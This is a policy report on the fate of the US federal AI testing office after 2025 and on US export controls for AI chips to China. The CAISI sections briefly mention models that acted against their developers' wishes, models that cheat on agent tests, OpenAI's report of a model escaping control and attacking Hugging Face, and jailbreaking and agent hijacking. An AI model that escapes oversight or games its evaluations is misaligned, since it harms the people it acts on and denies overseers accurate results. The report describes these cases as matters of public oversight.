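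The mission has barely changed since then. The tasks that SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed from the 2025 announcement reappear almost word for word in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's web page in November 2026, with "SI" in place of "AI". The larger differences are between the 2025 mission and the original one:

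| Work | Institute, 2023–2024 | Mission since June 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing US frontier models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements; unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Continued |
| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing | Security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards | Continued, with more stress on security |
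| Authenticating AI-generated content | A founding task | Not mentioned | Ended as a stated task |
| Harm to society and individual rights | Covered alongside national security | Not mentioned | Ended as a stated task |
| Rival countries' models | No standing task | Assess their abilities, their adoption and their security flaws, including hidden backdoors | Began |
| Dealings with other governments | Build a common approach to AI safety | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of US technology | Continued with a new aim |

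Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the June 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is a fair description of the testing, but it is less convincing for the office's foreign work, where the aim almost reversed, and for societal harms, which the mission no longer covers.

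The mission also doesn't mention models acting against their developers' wishes, as they did in the incidents that caused alarm in the summer of 2026. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, though the words "such as" leave room for other risks. The office's research blog does include a post on models that cheat when tested as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

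The July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, gave CAISI the further tasks of leading the testing of frontier models for national-security risks, together with their developers, and studying Chinese models, including how closely their answers followed the Communist Party's positions. The plan put the Commerce Department at the centre of several such efforts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argued that no federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth to support them all, and proposed a new laboratory sponsored by the department.

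### The halt to published evaluations

A week after Trump signed the June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its own reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and sharing its work with other agencies.

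There was a security case for holding some results back. Officials were increasingly worried that models like Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and an attacker might learn from a detailed review which model to use and for what. But CAISI could have removed the sensitive findings and published the rest. Rivalry between offices may also have contributed, since some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

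The halt had at least one exception. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, NIST released an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out on 16 June. CAISI rated its overall abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months before it, and its hacking abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months before it.

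To compare models, CAISI combined their results into a single scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91% of the time. A model 100 points higher has odds of $10^{100/400}$, or about 1.8, to one and solves it about 64% of the time.

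NIST (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust to jailbreaking and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working. NIST also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists these attacks.

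An evaluation like this can help a company choose a model or an official judge how far China is behind. The 2025 mission added this kind of work. The evaluation may have been exempt from the halt because it concerned a Chinese product, or because CAISI had begun it before the new policy took hold, but no official has explained the decision. In late November it was still the only item under news on the office's web page.

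CAISI seems to have tested Mythos as well, but it published no comparable report. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Anthropic's related model Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported findings privately, but the public has little evidence for judging how good its tests are.

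In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The administration has been no more open about the testing framework it completed that month. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. But Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

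### Changes of director and a closer tie to the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, a decision that Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him the same month and left in July. *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* (Johnson) reports that the Commerce Department gave no details of the circumstances. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) describes the departure as a resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his main job.

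During Fall's three months, the administration made its biggest decisions yet on AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended more on a contest for influence among people close to the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders.

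The name changed again that autumn. On 29 September, the day he signed the accord with the companies, Trump also issued an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order required the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The next day, NIST edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The name CAISSI was in use by 12 October. Since the tasks stayed the same, this second renaming matters far less than the first.

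The change in the office's supervision was more important. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, dates it to about April, when Lutnick invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI. The White House removed Burns in April, and Cairncross helped stop the publications two months later. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

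On 8 November an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The October and November accounts both rely on unnamed officials, and they differ on whether people were changing jobs or only reporting to someone new. Both describe control moving towards the White House, but neither describes a formal transfer of the office out of Commerce, and NIST still listed CAISSI as its own in late November.

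### Money and supporters

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it had received the same amount in each of the two previous years. Its work grew over that time, as it had more companies to deal with and Chinese models to assess. CAISI also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. The loan was spread over two years and brought the money available in 2026 to about $15 million.

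Comparisons with the British institute's budget vary depending on whether they include that loan. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer counts the full $15 million and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both figures imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

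A flat budget was still better than many people expected in February 2025, and the office had supporters in industry and Congress. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in the week that Trump signed the June 2026 order, and later asked policymakers to give the office more money. CAISI gives the company an expert outside check on its models but cannot order it to change anything. AI developers may also want a credible federal tester because it strengthens their case for replacing state rules with national ones. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined a permanent CAISI with preemption of many state AI laws.

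CAISI had support from both parties in Congress. Obernolte told a hearing in July that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also favoured that level of funding.

Kratsios told the same hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", because the government has to recruit people whom private companies would pay much more. He wanted experts to come for limited "tours of duty". Lutnick had reportedly asked Kratsios and one other White House official to help run the office.

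Security agencies had practical reasons to keep CAISI. It develops tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and can tell them when a new model is much better at hacking than earlier ones. Johnson reports that the White House had given this work higher priority by July. Cairncross's involvement suggests that security officials valued the tests more than the published reports.

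Carson credited lawmakers, industry groups and the public with the office's survival in June 2025. He leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so he had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success. He also did not say in his statement who persuaded Lutnick. The votes and budget requests are better evidence of broad support, but they came after the office had survived.

### Attempts to write the office into law

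Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 to put the institute on a statutory footing, and neither bill became law. Obernolte tried again in June 2026 with the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would change the office's legal position from one that Commerce may keep to one that Commerce must have. The draft of 16 June would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and contains these main provisions:

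- Commerce must set up the center within NIST in 60 days and appoint a director within three months.
- Developers can sign voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security.
- The center must publish a definition of the frontier systems it covers within 180 days. (Under Trump's June order, the tests behind the equivalent definition are classified.)
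- The White House must include the director in any process it convenes between agencies on AI policy, and the director can send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
- Commerce can hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules on recruitment and pay.
- Congress authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but the law expires five years after enactment.

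The draft gives the director no power to make or enforce rules. The center could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal or state government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These terms make it easier for companies to cooperate, but they also mean a serious finding would lead to action only if the developer chose to act or another agency had its own evidence and legal power.

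The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the annual authorisation to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. Chairman Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million each year.

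The bill, H.R. 9363, seems to have gone no further by November 2026. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found lawmakers busy with other matters at the start of September, when the Senate was still on its summer break. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The unanimous committee vote gives a new version a good chance, and the incoming Democratic majorities may want to spend more on it.

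### Survival and independence

As of late November 2026, the office still existed only by decision of the Commerce Department, the same weak legal basis it had in 2023. It had a small budget and respected specialists, who in mid-2026 included Paul Christiano, formerly head of model alignment at OpenAI. Companies gave it models to test, and it had a role in the government's new review framework. But it served only part of its original purpose, so the best label is *repurposed*.

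The change of purpose may have saved the institute. It looked close to collapse in February 2025, acquired a mission that suited the new administration in June, and then signed up more companies. But the change was smaller than the new name suggested, because the institute had tested models for hacking and biological risks from the start. Congress had also given it $10 million a year before the renaming. Lutnick might have kept a useful testing team even under the old name.

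Critics of the 2026 changes emphasise what the office lost. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such powerful institutions. Other critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Nobody has produced evidence of an altered finding, but the halt to publication makes one much harder to detect. Some observers expect closer ties to the White House to bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. By early November no funding increase had been announced, and the handling of Mythos suggests that decision-makers could ignore the office's work.

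The office never had much formal independence. Its director always answered to the Commerce Department, and through it to the president. Biden's officials let the staff publish their results, and Trump's officials did too for a year after the 2025 renaming. The change of purpose therefore did not require the office to stop publishing, which was a separate decision made in June 2026. The argument that the office survived the 2025 changes is right, and so is the complaint that it lost its public function a year later.

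Obernolte's bill would stop a commerce secretary from closing the office while the law was in force. But it would let the director decide whether to publish evaluations and would not protect the director from dismissal, so a White House that wanted to keep an evaluation private could still remove a director who planned to publish it.

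## Export controls on AI chips for China

Since 2025 CAISI has measured how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. The government tries to keep them behind mainly through export controls, which have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. The law behind the controls did not change in 2025, and in early December 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, still could not sell its newest ones there. But the administration has greatly relaxed the limits on which chips can be sold. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China under Biden's rules.

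### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in 2018 as part of a defence bill. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Act authorises officials to keep a list of controlled goods, require licences for exporting them and regulate their resale abroad. The Act doesn't specify which AI chips to control or which licences to refuse, so the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen the chip controls without asking Congress.

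The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first AI chip rule on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export chips to China if they met thresholds for both processing speed and data exchange with other chips (at least 600 gigabytes a second). BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, and argued that AI models trained on such chips could help design weapons. The rule also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, which was essential because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips.

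Nvidia's A100 chip met both criteria, so selling it to China required a licence. The company responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second, so Chinese firms could buy them without a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023. According to the National Law Review, the new rule dropped the data-exchange test and relied on a chip's processing performance, with a second measure for performance relative to chip area. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the aim was to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Officials would normally refuse applications for China, under a "presumption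 of denial".

Some companies complained that the 2022 rule came with too little warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A further rule in December 2024 restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

### How the thresholds sort the chips

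The 2023 rule measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length of each operation}$$

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Many AI chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same result for both. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of $989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives $1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$. A manufacturer therefore can't get under a threshold by quoting the slower speed.

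Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The rule also covers some weaker chips based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, these are chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

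Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside both bands. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is $148 \times 16 = 2{,}368$, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is $2{,}368 / 814 \approx 2.9$, just under 3.2. When BIS published the rule, Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a licence.

But TPP does not measure memory speed. A chip has to read much of the model from memory to generate each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than calculating speed once a model is in use. The H20 calculates at only 15% of the H100's speed but reads from memory faster, so it ran large models well despite being a poor chip for training them.

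| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Position for China in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
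| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### The H20 and the 15% payment

The Trump administration began by tightening the controls. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speeds, because such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, so it published no new rule. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

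The administration reversed itself three months later. In mid-July, after lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant H20 licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips, and said he had first asked for 20%.

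Lawyers doubted that the government could legally take the money. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods on that ground. The Export Control Reform Act also bars officials from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The administration could argue that the payments were not a tax because the companies had agreed to make them. No court settled the matter. The companies best placed to sue wanted the licences, and the government published no regulation for anyone else to challenge.

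The arrangement produced little revenue. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter ending in October 2025, and 15% of that would be about $7.5 million.

### The H200 decision and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for 25% of the sales, according to JD Supra. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales. In July Lutnick had defended H20 sales by saying that China would not get even America's third-best chip, but the H200 was only one generation behind Nvidia's newest products.

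BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. These limits sit just above the MI325X and well below Blackwell. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. To qualify for the easier review, an exporter must meet several conditions, set out by the Bureau of Industry and Security:

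- Exports must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers.
- No military or intelligence user may receive the chips or use them remotely.
- The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and secures the site.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.

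The limit on quantity is the easiest to check, since the exporter knows its own sales. The ban on military use is much harder to enforce once the chips are in China, because enforcement depends heavily on what the buyer discloses about its customers. BIS promised to check the certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate, but did not commit to inspecting sites.

The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users inside China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that re-exports and transfers of the same chips still face a presumption of denial. Sales to the overseas branches of Chinese companies face the same presumption. In principle, a Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

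The requirement to ship from the United States also helped the government collect its 25%. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a parallel tariff used the same performance thresholds as the export rule. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia must bring them into the United States for testing and pay the tariff before it can send them to China. An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form. But the government exempted chips for American data centres, so a challenger could argue that the tariff is an export tax collected earlier.

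### Licences and deliveries in 2026

The US licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China well before the chips shipped. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that these exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that the number of licensed buyers was still growing. Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

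By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was withholding permission to import the chips. In August it let ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the internet company Tencent take their first deliveries. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

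By November the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

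The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. An H200 typically costs $25,000 to $30,000, so $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Very few had reached China or Hong Kong before mid-July, so earlier sales can't account for the rest of the stockpile. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile was smaller than reported. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion would be about $600 million.

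On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said more generally that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market. The January rule remained in force, so Nvidia could still apply for licences.

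### Authority, ban and enforcement

The chip controls have three parts, each of which can survive without the others. One part, the legal authority, is intact, and the administration has used it both to restrict exports of the H20 and to allow exports of the H200.

The ban on the best chips also survives, but it depends on officials' judgement. Blackwell chips face a presumption of denial, which the Commerce Department could lift as it did for the H200. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip, but in November that he would keep the most advanced chips for American customers. As of early December 2026, the controls as a whole are best described as *narrowed*. BIS still gives national security as their purpose, although the payments and the link to trade talks suggest that the White House also values them for revenue and bargaining power.

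Enforcement has always been weaker than the written rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 to police all kinds of exports, including machine tools and software.

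Prosecutors have brought some large smuggling cases. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* points out that they unsealed one involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision. The prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company before the chips were exported. Licensed sales might weaken the market for smuggled H200s, but they do not reduce the incentive to smuggle Blackwell chips.

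In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

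Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, but Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. He had resigned in November after reports about the relationship, and returned within two weeks. The inquiry has since widened to the government's conduct. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

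Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Better policing would not solve this problem, because renting time on a chip in another country is generally not an export under current law. A Chinese company can therefore train a model, without smuggling, on chips it could not lawfully import.

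By late November 2026, federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

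### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. AI developers write much of their software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and switching is expensive. Supporters also argue that if Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the profits to develop better chips that it can later sell worldwide. Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Kessler made a milder case in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, writing that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump also promised benefits for jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

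As evidence, Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia did lose business, and Huawei has gained customers as a result.

Opponents argue that computing power is what Chinese AI companies lack most, and that selling it to them gives away an American advantage. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said at the December hearing that Huang had spent years boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. She and other Senate Democrats had pressed Trump on the controls during his September meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Many Republicans and part of the AI industry agree. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to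 North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Nvidia's.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an H200 sold to China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total computing power. An American sale would mainly take business from Huawei if Huawei could supply everything Chinese companies wanted. Otherwise, the sale lets a company train or run a model that would have had to wait. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and a smaller share in the next two. If that estimate is right, most H200 sales would add to China's computing power.

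The events of 2026 also weaken the argument that selling chips to China will keep it dependent on American technology. Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce that dependence, even though Chinese companies were short of chips. A government willing to restrict imports during a shortage will probably not let its industry become dependent again. Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing came to distrust American suppliers because of the controls. That may be true, but it is an argument about whether to impose the controls in 2022, and lifting them now would not restore the trust.

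CAISI's July 2026 evaluation put the best Chinese open-weight model about six months behind American models on overall ability. That gap doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls. One side can take it as proof that the controls failed, and the other as proof that China would have caught up with more chips.

### Bills that would limit officials' discretion

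Lawmakers who distrust these decisions have tried to write some of them into law. Their first serious attempt was the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December. A month later BIS adopted a similar licensing condition, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, though BIS can drop it at any time.

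In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got a stronger measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's 2027 defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers were trying to add two related bills at the same time. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the Chinese government's objections. In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the allegations about Huang had given the bills new momentum (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

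Scott had not publicly supported the measures before the morning of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed, and describes the three bills:

| Bill | What it would do | What officials would still decide |
|---|---|---|
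| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Whether to license weaker chips such as the H200 |
| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Which method to use, and how to respond when a chip goes missing |
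| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to align their controls | Whether to permit servicing, which negotiators had first meant to ban |

The bills would require some of the controls that the law now only authorises. The change would be greatest for Blackwell chips, because officials could no longer approve their export. For the H200, Congress would gain only a chance to object. An earlier House version copied the procedure for arms sales, in which both chambers must pass a resolution to block a sale and the president can veto it. If the final text does the same, blocking a licence over Trump's opposition would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

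None of this was law on 4 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills in the defence package but had not released its text, and Trump could still veto it. Congress overrode his veto of the 2021 defence bill, the only override of his first term. If he signed this one in December 2026, an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would run until June 2028. Unless Congress extended the ban, his Commerce Department would then decide again whether to allow sales for the last seven months of his term.

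## The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration's last major chip rule applied to the whole world, not mainly to China. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, on 15 January 2025, under the same 2018 statute as the China controls. Four months later, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally withdraw it until 19 November 2026.

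### Three groups of countries

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries, and to help American AI spread elsewhere. Officials also wanted to make it harder for China to get chips through third countries.

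The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. The terms depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration moves ahead with much-criticized AI diffusion legislation* names the 18 allies, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the countries under US arms embargoes.

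| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), plus Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand | No licence needed |
| Middle group | All other countries | Licences normally granted up to a national cap, then refused |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, plus Macau | Licences normally refused, whatever the quantity |

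The middle group contained more than 120 countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. It also contained 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, so the rule treated countries within the EU's single market differently.

### The national cap and the ways around it

Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap in H100s was

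$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 49{,}900$$

Faster chips would have used more of the cap, which would have covered only about 21,900 of Nvidia's B200s, at a TPP of 36,000 each. A country could have doubled its cap by giving the US government certain assurances, but India and Iceland had the same starting cap.

Several kinds of export did not count against the cap. A buyer in the middle group could get up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as a way to speed up small orders. Companies that design, make or store chips had a separate exception to protect the supply chain.

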